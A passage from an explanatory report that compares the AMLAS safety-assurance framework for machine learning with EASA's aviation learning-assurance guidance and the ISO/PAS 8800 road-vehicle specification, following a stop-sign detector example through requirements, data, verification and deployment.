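A neural network breaks this chain because none of its learned parameters corresponds to a requirement. EASA explains in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* that the old approach still works for the system as a whole, but not for the parts that learn from data. Learning assurance covers those parts through planned actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must also perform as required, generalise to new data and be robust.

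### From research reports to proposed rules

EASA worked out many of the ideas with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for aircraft. Their first joint report, in 2020, studied a neural network that guides an aircraft to the runway. A second report, in 2021, covered matters the first had left open, such as running the network on aircraft hardware.

Aviation Today (2021) reported on EASA's first draft guidance that May. The draft covered Level 1 systems, which help a person decide what to do. EASA published the finished paper in December 2021. Issue 02, published in March 2024, added Level 2 systems, which can act by themselves while a person supervises and can override them.

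In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, where a person may only monitor from a distance or play no part at all. Comments closed on 12 August, and Issue 02 still appears to be the latest final version.

EASA is also turning the guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. EASA had also not yet published a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to individual fields of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) had reported that it was planned for 2026.

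Industry is writing a matching standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. A presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) describes the standard's basic unit, the machine learning constituent, as one or more models together with the data processing they need. This unit is close to what AMLAS calls the component.

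The concept paper is not binding, but EASA can already refer to it when it sets the conditions for approving a particular aircraft.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. EASA's process for machine learning looks like a W because it goes down and up twice, first to produce a trained model and then to put that model on the aircraft's computer. The codes in brackets refer to objectives in Issue 02.

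1. **Requirements management (DA-02 to DA-09).** Engineers write the component's requirements, define its operational design domain and set quality requirements for the data. Experts then check them.
2. **Data management (DM-01 to DM-07).** The team collects, labels and prepares the data, and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
3. **Learning process management (LM-01 to LM-04).** Developers choose the type of model, the loss function and the acceptable levels of robustness. They also put a limit on how much worse the model could perform in operation than in development.
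4. **Training (LM-05 to LM-07).** Developers train the model, use the validation set to compare versions, and show that they can reproduce the training.
5. **Learning process verification (LM-08 to LM-15).** The team runs the trained model on the test set and checks how it copes with sensor noise and bad conditions.
6. **Model implementation (IMP-01 to IMP-05).** Engineers convert the trained model into one that runs on the aircraft's computer, called the inference model.
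7. **Inference model verification (IMP-06 to IMP-11).** The team repeats the main tests on the inference model, then tests it with the real sensors and the rest of the system.
8. **Independent verification of data and learning (DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12).** The team checks that all the earlier checks were complete. EASA calls this "verification of verification".

The process ends with ordinary system tests (DA-10). As in AMLAS, engineers can return to an earlier step at any point. EASA warns that going back after a failed test may invalidate the test set, so the team may need a new one.

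Developers often make decisions that create new requirements. Shrinking the images before detection, for example, matters for safety even though no system requirement mentions image size. In the first step, DA-08 and DA-09 require developers to report such "derived" requirements to the people doing the system's safety assessment, which would have helped the stop-sign team.

The last step only requires the team to evaluate performance over all pairs of parameters in the operational design domain, which can still miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine.

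### Matching the objectives to the AMLAS stages

Neither York nor EASA appears to have published a mapping between AMLAS and these objectives. The matches in this table are unofficial and come from comparing the two texts.

| AMLAS stage | Closest EASA objectives | What EASA adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | CO-04, SA-01, DA-02, DA-06 | The safety assessment of the system, which AMLAS takes as an input |
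| 2. Safety requirements | DA-02, DA-03, DA-07 to DA-09, part of LM-02 | Security, functional and interface requirements |
| 3. Data management | DA-04, DA-05, DM-01 to DM-08 | Tracing data to their source and protecting them from corruption |
| 4. Model learning | LM-01 to LM-08, LM-11, LM-15 | Limits on the generalisation gap, and evidence that training is stable and reproducible |
| 5. Model verification | LM-09, LM-10, LM-12 to LM-14, LM-16 | Tests with inputs from outside the operational design domain |
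| 6. Model deployment | IMP-01 to IMP-12, DA-10, and the EXP objectives on monitoring | A step-by-step comparison of the trained and inference models |

Three objectives have no AMLAS stage of their own. DA-01 requires a plan for the whole process, CM-01 requires version control, and QA-01 requires quality assurance. An AMLAS team would normally cover these through its engineering procedures.

AMLAS and EASA also divide and name their data sets differently. EASA's training and validation sets together correspond to AMLAS's development data, and its test set is closest to AMLAS's verification data. EASA has no separate equivalent of AMLAS's internal test data.

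### Meeting objectives and arguing a case

A company following EASA's approach shows that it has met each objective, usually by a method the regulator has accepted. If it uses AMLAS, it has to explain why its evidence is good enough and how the pieces together support the claim that the component is safe.

A list of objectives makes it harder to leave something out. LM-11, for example, requires developers to analyse what happens if they change some training data or start from different random numbers. No AMLAS activity requires this analysis. If the stop-sign team trained its detector five times and one version failed badly in fog, the team would have reason to doubt its training method, even if the version it chose passed.

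But a company could meet the objectives one by one without explaining why meeting them all makes the component safe. DA-07 requires the company to validate its requirements, so an expert reviewer could catch the problems with MLR1. AMLAS also requires a separate written justification of the translation. A company seeking approval could use EASA's objectives as a checklist and the AMLAS patterns to explain why the component is safe.

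The two also differ in how they scale the work. Aviation engineers give each part a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Issue 02 adjusts its objectives to this level and to the system's AI level. AMLAS also calls for more independence and better evidence when the risk is higher, but lets the team decide how much more.

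EASA also rules out some systems based on their level. For now, it will not accept supervised learning in parts at level A or B, and it limits unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, to level D. Even an excellent AMLAS safety case would not change this. EASA says it will reconsider the limits when it has more experience.

Issue 02 is also more specific about changes, with a table showing which objectives apply again. If a company moves an approved model to a new computer, it can reuse most of its evidence on data and training but has to repeat the implementation steps. If it uses the model for a new purpose, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft, almost every objective applies again. AMLAS has no such table, so a team has to work out for itself which evidence is still valid.

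### The trained model and the inference model

The 2025 version of AMLAS has a claim about differences between the planned and actual platform, but EASA separates the trained model from the inference model much more sharply. Engineers must state how far the two models' outputs may differ, then check that the difference stays within this tolerance.

If the stop-sign team compared the outputs from before and after conversion image by image, it would see which signs the converted detector no longer detects and which it newly detects. The overall scores don't show these changes.

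EASA also controls when engineers can make such changes. Quantisation and pruning (removing parts of a network) can alter a model's behaviour, so the team has to deal with them during training, before the main verification. Later conversions must keep the behaviour the same, within the agreed tolerance. The boundary is not completely clear, because EASA also lists a change to simpler arithmetic among the permitted later steps. The team would have to measure the effect of a change to know whether it belongs in training or can come later.

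### Putting a number on generalisation

AMLAS requires evidence that a model works on unseen data. EASA's LM-04 requires a number, called a generalisation bound. EASA defines the generalisation gap, G, as the difference between the model's error in development and its error in operation. The bound is a value that G is smaller than with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

One well-known bound is

G < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N],

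where N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern the type of model can fit. The bound improves with more data and gets worse with a more complex model.

For a neural network, these bounds can require an impractical amount of training data. If d is 7.5 million, the number of parameters in SMIRK's pedestrian detector, the developers would need about 930 billion training images to guarantee a gap below one percentage point. The true value of d is probably higher. EASA accepts that these bounds are often too loose for large models "without an unreasonable amount of training data".

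It suggests using a large test set instead, because a bound based on test results does not depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent test images are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The images must come from real operating conditions, in the right proportions. The deliberately difficult verification data in AMLAS cannot be used to calculate this bound, so an aviation team would also need a representative test set.

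LM-14 requires the team to verify its bound using the test set. If the bound came from that same test set, the check is circular, and the team would need another independent set to make it meaningful.

### Explanations and the people who use the system

EASA requires explanations for two groups. Engineers, regulators and accident investigators need details of how a model reached its results. Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations they can understand in the time available. AMLAS mentions that some models are easier to interpret, but none of its six patterns includes a claim about explanations.

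EASA also has a chapter on human factors, which covers how a person and the system share tasks, communicate and deal with errors. Another objective, ET-08, requires companies to assess whether users will lose their skills and to train them accordingly. For the prostate software, this would mean finding out whether pathologists become worse at spotting cancer without it. In AMLAS, the system description includes the clinicians, and someone else has to check that it is realistic.

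In September 2026, EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The findings from the British hospitals support this.

### Using AMLAS evidence for one objective

LM-13 requires a company to verify that its trained model is robust in adverse conditions. If the stop-sign detector were an aviation product, its AMLAS documents would provide part of the evidence:

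| Tests that EASA expects | AMLAS evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult conditions within the operational design domain, such as fog and snow | The robustness requirement MLR2 in [H], images in [P] and results in [Z] | Snow, unless the engineers exclude it from the domain |
| Inputs from outside the domain | Perhaps some entries in the version 1 erroneous behaviour log [DD] | Planned tests, with a stated safe response to each input |
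| Inputs designed to make the model fail | Formal verification results in [Z], if the team produced any | A systematic search for altered images that fool the detector |

The first row is the strongest, and the verification record [AA] would help explain why the team chose those images. The other two rows need new work, because MLR2 covers only conditions in which the detector is supposed to succeed. For an unfamiliar input, the safe response may be to report that the detector cannot be trusted.

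IMP-10 then requires robustness tests on the inference model. The tests that the stop-sign team reran on the car's computer would count towards this, but only for the conditions they covered.

### Objectives that are hard to verify

Some of these objectives require more than current methods can prove. In Issue 02, EASA acknowledges that today's technology may fall short of some objectives and that several of the hardest still have no accepted methods at the highest assurance levels. It describes formal methods as promising but limited to local properties, such as small changes to one image. It expects data completeness to require extensive expert judgement in most cases.

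EASA set up a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods. Airbus Protect and two French partners, LNE and Numalis, studied data quality, generalisation and robustness. They used three examples: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

In *MLEAP*, the summary of the project's final report of May 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identify more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. None of the tools they tested could separate out even some of these factors. The tools gave useful hints about tables and images, but nothing helpful about speech data. The team concludes that no single method is enough and that experts have to interpret the results.

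The project also found problems with generalisation bounds. Some measures based on the size of a network's weights can give better scores to networks that generalise worse. A company could therefore calculate a bound correctly and still learn nothing useful about its model. Test results are more trustworthy, but they cover only a sample and cannot guarantee performance throughout the operational design domain.

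MLEAP recommends first using the operational design domain to decide what data to collect, then using the trained model's mistakes to find what is missing. This is sensible, and close to how AMLAS teams move between Stages 3 and 4. It also means that to show it has met the data objectives, a company has to explain why several imperfect measurements, and the experts' interpretation of them, justify confidence in the data, since a score alone is not enough. It could use the AMLAS data argument to do this.

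## AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

Carmakers have their own guidance on machine learning. The main document is *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, known as ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), an official ISO document but not yet a full international standard, which would need wider agreement among ISO's members.

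The specification is 172 pages long and applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It focuses on machine learning but does not go into particular methods, such as deep neural networks. It covers AI that performs a vehicle function and AI that acts as a safeguard, so it would apply to both SMIRK's pedestrian detector and its anomaly detector.

According to ISO, AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for ISO/PAS 8800 to set detailed requirements. Each project has to build its own argument that the system is safe enough. York chose safety cases for much the same reason. The specification sets no minimum recall, for example, so the stop-sign team has to justify its own.

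### How it extends the older car standards

*Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) describes ISO 26262, the standard on faults, as the car industry's version of IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics in general. A company that follows ISO 26262 appoints a safety manager, writes a safety plan, and arranges safety reviews and audits. Engineers give each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, based on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could prevent the harm. Level D requires the most rigorous work, unlike in aviation, where the strictest level is A.

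Faults can be random, such as a chip failure, or systematic, such as a software bug present in every car. For level D, the standard's target for dangerous random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one in 100 million hours. Under SR1, the stop-sign detector can miss a sign in one frame out of 20 even when every chip and line of code works as designed. ISO 21448 covers this kind of poor performance.

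ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to cover faults in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to cover their poor performance. A company may need only one of the older standards. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to it, but ISO 21448 does not, because the controller does not have to understand the car's surroundings.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) covers a similar case, a model that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. The paper uses ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448, because the system has no complex sensors. The first step is to decide which parts of the system engineers can develop under ISO 26262 alone. In the stop-sign car, those parts would probably include the brake controller, while the detector would need all three documents.

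### The AI safety lifecycle

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to the engineers responsible for the vehicle. Its AI safety lifecycle begins with the requirements they allocate to the AI system, which is roughly equivalent to the component in AMLAS.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British standards body, in January 2025, gives a worked example of the lifecycle and lists the main requirements for several phases. The team first refines the allocated requirements and defines the input space, which covers both the roads, weather and objects the car may meet and the format of the data that reaches the model, such as image size. Each refined requirement must trace back to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of error.

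The team then chooses a type of AI and decides how to reduce its errors. The team can improve the model, for example through better training, or change the architecture around it, perhaps by adding a second detector. The data have their own lifecycle, from collection to maintenance, and the team has to analyse how flaws in the data could make the system unsafe.

Every test of an AI component needs a pass or fail criterion. Engineers choose test cases with methods from ISO 26262, such as trying values at the edge of a permitted range or using experience to guess where errors are likely. They test the components separately, then the whole AI system, and finally check the allocated requirements in the vehicle system.

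Separate clauses cover safety analysis, operation on the road, and confidence in the software tools. The assurance argument draws on all this work. As in AMLAS, the team may have to return to an earlier phase if it gets a bad result at any point.

### The stop-sign detector again

The BSI example will be familiar, because Hawkins, the first author of AMLAS version 1, takes the stop-sign detector through part of the lifecycle. The requirements are almost the same as those in the 2025 account of AMLAS:

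| Phase | What the use case contains |
|---|---|
| Allocated safety requirements | Find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames (SR1), limit false detections (SR2) and place signs to within 1.2 metres (SR3) |
| AI system design: requirements | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 (MLR1), over six features such as rain and fog (MLR2) |
| Data | About 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign and 20% of each class held back for internal tests |
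| AI system design: model | A YOLO detector that starts from a network built for an autonomous truck |
| Verification | Mean average precision stays at 0.90 or higher up to a haze level of 0.5 |

One difference is in SR2, which in the 2025 account of AMLAS requires the probability of a false detection to be below 1% in each frame. In the BSI version, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" when no stop sign is present. Hawkins presumably means that the component must avoid false detections in more than 99% of these frames, but a tester could read the sentence as permitting them in up to 99%. A review of the requirements, as in Activity 4, should catch this ambiguity.

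The data are also too few for the requirements. Hawkins wants examples of all the relevant features for every class of sign. The six features in MLR2 have 1,728 combinations, so 43 classes would need

43 × 1,728 = 74,304 images

with just one image for each. Some combinations are not viable, but one image of each would be far too few anyway. Hawkins fills some of the gaps with simple mathematical models of fog and with generative AI for rain and glare, then checks a random sample of the generated images.

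Hawkins does not name the image collection, but the numbers closely match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of 51,839 images in 43 classes. If it is this one, a more basic problem is that each image is a close-up of a single sign. Close-ups can teach a network to tell signs apart, but not to find a small, distant sign in a street scene.

The use case goes through the lifecycle once and stops after verification. Its argument has five parts, which follow the first five AMLAS stages, and does not cover deployment. Hawkins also assumes that somebody else deals with hardware faults and with systematic faults in the car's computer. The example shows that AMLAS evidence fits into much of ISO/PAS 8800, but it does not show what a complete case would look like.

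### Matching the clauses to AMLAS

Neither ISO nor York appears to have published a clause-by-clause mapping, and the BSI use case comes closest. The matches below are therefore an unofficial reading of the specification's contents and the use case. The letters come from the 2025 version of AMLAS unless otherwise noted in the table.

| ISO/PAS 8800 clause | Closest match in AMLAS | What ISO/PAS 8800 adds |
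|---|---|---|
| 6. AI in vehicle safety engineering | Stage 1: [A] to [E] | Links to ISO 26262 and a model of how errors arise |
| 7. AI safety management | None | Management of the whole lifecycle |
| 8. Assurance arguments | The six completed arguments: [G], [K], [T], [Y], [CC] and [JJ] | Guidance on evaluating the argument |
| 9. AI safety requirements | Stages 1 and 2: [E], [H] and [J] | Requirements based on possible causes of error, and a record of known weaknesses |
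| 10. Technology, architecture and development | Stages 2 and 4: [H], [U], [V] and [X]; the platform checks in Stage 6 | Safeguards in the architecture around the model |
| 11. Data | Stage 3: [L] to [Q], and [S] | Safety analysis and maintenance of the data |
| 12. Verification and validation | Stage 5: [Z] and [AA]; integration tests in Stage 6: [GG] and [HH] | Validation in the vehicle system |
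| 13. Safety analysis | Part of the erroneous behaviour log, [DD] in version 1 | A systematic search for causes |
| 14. Operation | Claim G6.4 in Stage 6 | Field data and regular re-evaluation of the argument |
| 15. Frameworks and tools | Part of [U] and [DD] | Reasons to trust each tool |

The requirements for the model, MLR1 and MLR2, could belong to clause 9 or clause 10. Hawkins derives them during AI system design.

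AMLAS is stronger on the argument itself, because its patterns show where every document goes. ISO's draft of August 2024 also has an argument pattern, for supervised learning, in an annex that includes examples of assurance claim points. The published specification has an annex with an example argument, but this annex is informative, so a company can conform to ISO/PAS 8800 without using it.

### Whether AMLAS influenced the specification

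Paterson and colleagues say AMLAS has supported industry guidance for cars, and cite ISO/PAS 8800 as the example. The specification's foreword and introduction do not mention AMLAS, though they name ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and several other ISO documents. The bibliography, where a citation would be most likely, is available only in the paid edition.

AMLAS came early enough that it could have influenced ISO/PAS 8800. York published AMLAS in February 2021, and *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, says work on ISO/PAS 8800 started on 10 September 2021. There are also personal links between the two. According to a profile on AcademicJobs, Simon Burton convenes the ISO working group and led the development of the specification. Burton had already written *Mind the Gaps* with Ibrahim Habli, one of the AMLAS team. Hawkins sits on the British committee that mirrors the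 ISO subcommittee.

The assurance claim points in the draft are weaker evidence because they are a standard part of GSN and predate AMLAS. York's ideas may well have reached the working group, but the public text does not show which ones the group adopted.

### What an AMLAS team would still have to add

To meet ISO/PAS 8800, a team with a complete AMLAS safety case for a stop-sign detector could reuse most of its evidence on requirements, data, training and testing. The remaining work would mostly concern the causes of errors and the system around the detector.

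The team would need ISO 26262 evidence for the hardware and the conventional software. AMLAS has no activity for finding out what happens if a memory fault in the car changes one of the detector's weights. The team would also need formal safety management, with a plan and people responsible for it.

Next, it would need a safety analysis. One method in ISO's draft is STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), in which engineers define the scope, draw how the parts of the system control one another, identify unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause each one. In the stop-sign car, an unsafe action would be failing to brake for a sign, and the obvious cause would be that the detector missed it.

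Hawkins mentions that the car's object database has limited room, so it has to merge some objects and discard others. This suggests another cause. On a busy street, the database might discard a stop sign that the detector had found in every frame. The detector would still pass Stage 5, and more training images would not help. The engineers would have to change the rule for discarding objects.

The data need a similar analysis. Engineers using AMLAS start from the properties that good data should have and check for them. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they must also look for flaws in the data and trace the possible consequences. For example, tired labellers might skip signs mostly hidden by leaves, and the detector would then learn to treat them as background. The team can then have a second person label a sample of images of leafy streets to check for missed signs.

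Confidence in tools is easy to overlook. Suppose a bug makes a scoring program skip every image in which the detector reports nothing. A detector that finds the sign in 80 of 100 images, each containing one sign, and reports nothing in the other 20 would get a recall of 100%. If the developers and the verification team use the same program, keeping their data separate will not reveal the bug. The team could catch it by running the program on a few images with known answers, including some missed signs. Under AMLAS, developers should record their tools in the log, but there is no separate claim that the tools work.

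Finally, the team would have to plan for the detector's operation after release. The 2025 version of AMLAS covers this in a single claim, G6.4, while ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on it. That clause covers collecting data from the field, assessing new risks, and retraining and reapproving the model. It also covers re-evaluating the assurance argument regularly, even if nothing has obviously gone wrong. The stop-sign team could, for example, check every few months whether drivers have had to brake for signs the car missed.

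### The requirement that both take for granted

ISO/PAS 8800 connects the AI system to the rest of the vehicle more closely than AMLAS does. If the detector fails a requirement, or meets it only in some conditions, the team has to report this to the vehicle's engineers. Hawkins suggests that the engineers might then restrict the car to driving in fog no thicker than a certain level.

However, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already turned the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that engineers have not done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but can ask a person to take over. AMLAS makes a similar assumption in A1.1, so following both documents does not solve the problem.

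In the BSI use case, Hawkins, like Paterson and colleagues, does not show how to get from a permissible number of missed signs to the figure of 95% of frames. A real team would have to do this calculation before either AMLAS or ISO/PAS 8800 could help. Hawkins also says the analysis follows ISO 26262, although a detector that misses a sign without malfunctioning falls under ISO 21448.

### The planned successor

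The 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 is still current in December 2026. Under ISO's rules, a publicly available specification lasts up to three years, and ISO can extend it once by up to three more. ISO must therefore extend, replace or withdraw ISO/PAS 8800 by December 2027.

ISO is preparing a replacement. In February, ISO (2026) listed proposals for two new parts, both still labelled PAS, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first part as a project for a full international standard, under the title *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*. This part is at an early stage and will supply the vocabulary for a whole series. There appears to be no public record of similar progress on the second part. A team starting work now should use the 2024 edition and expect some of its terms to change.
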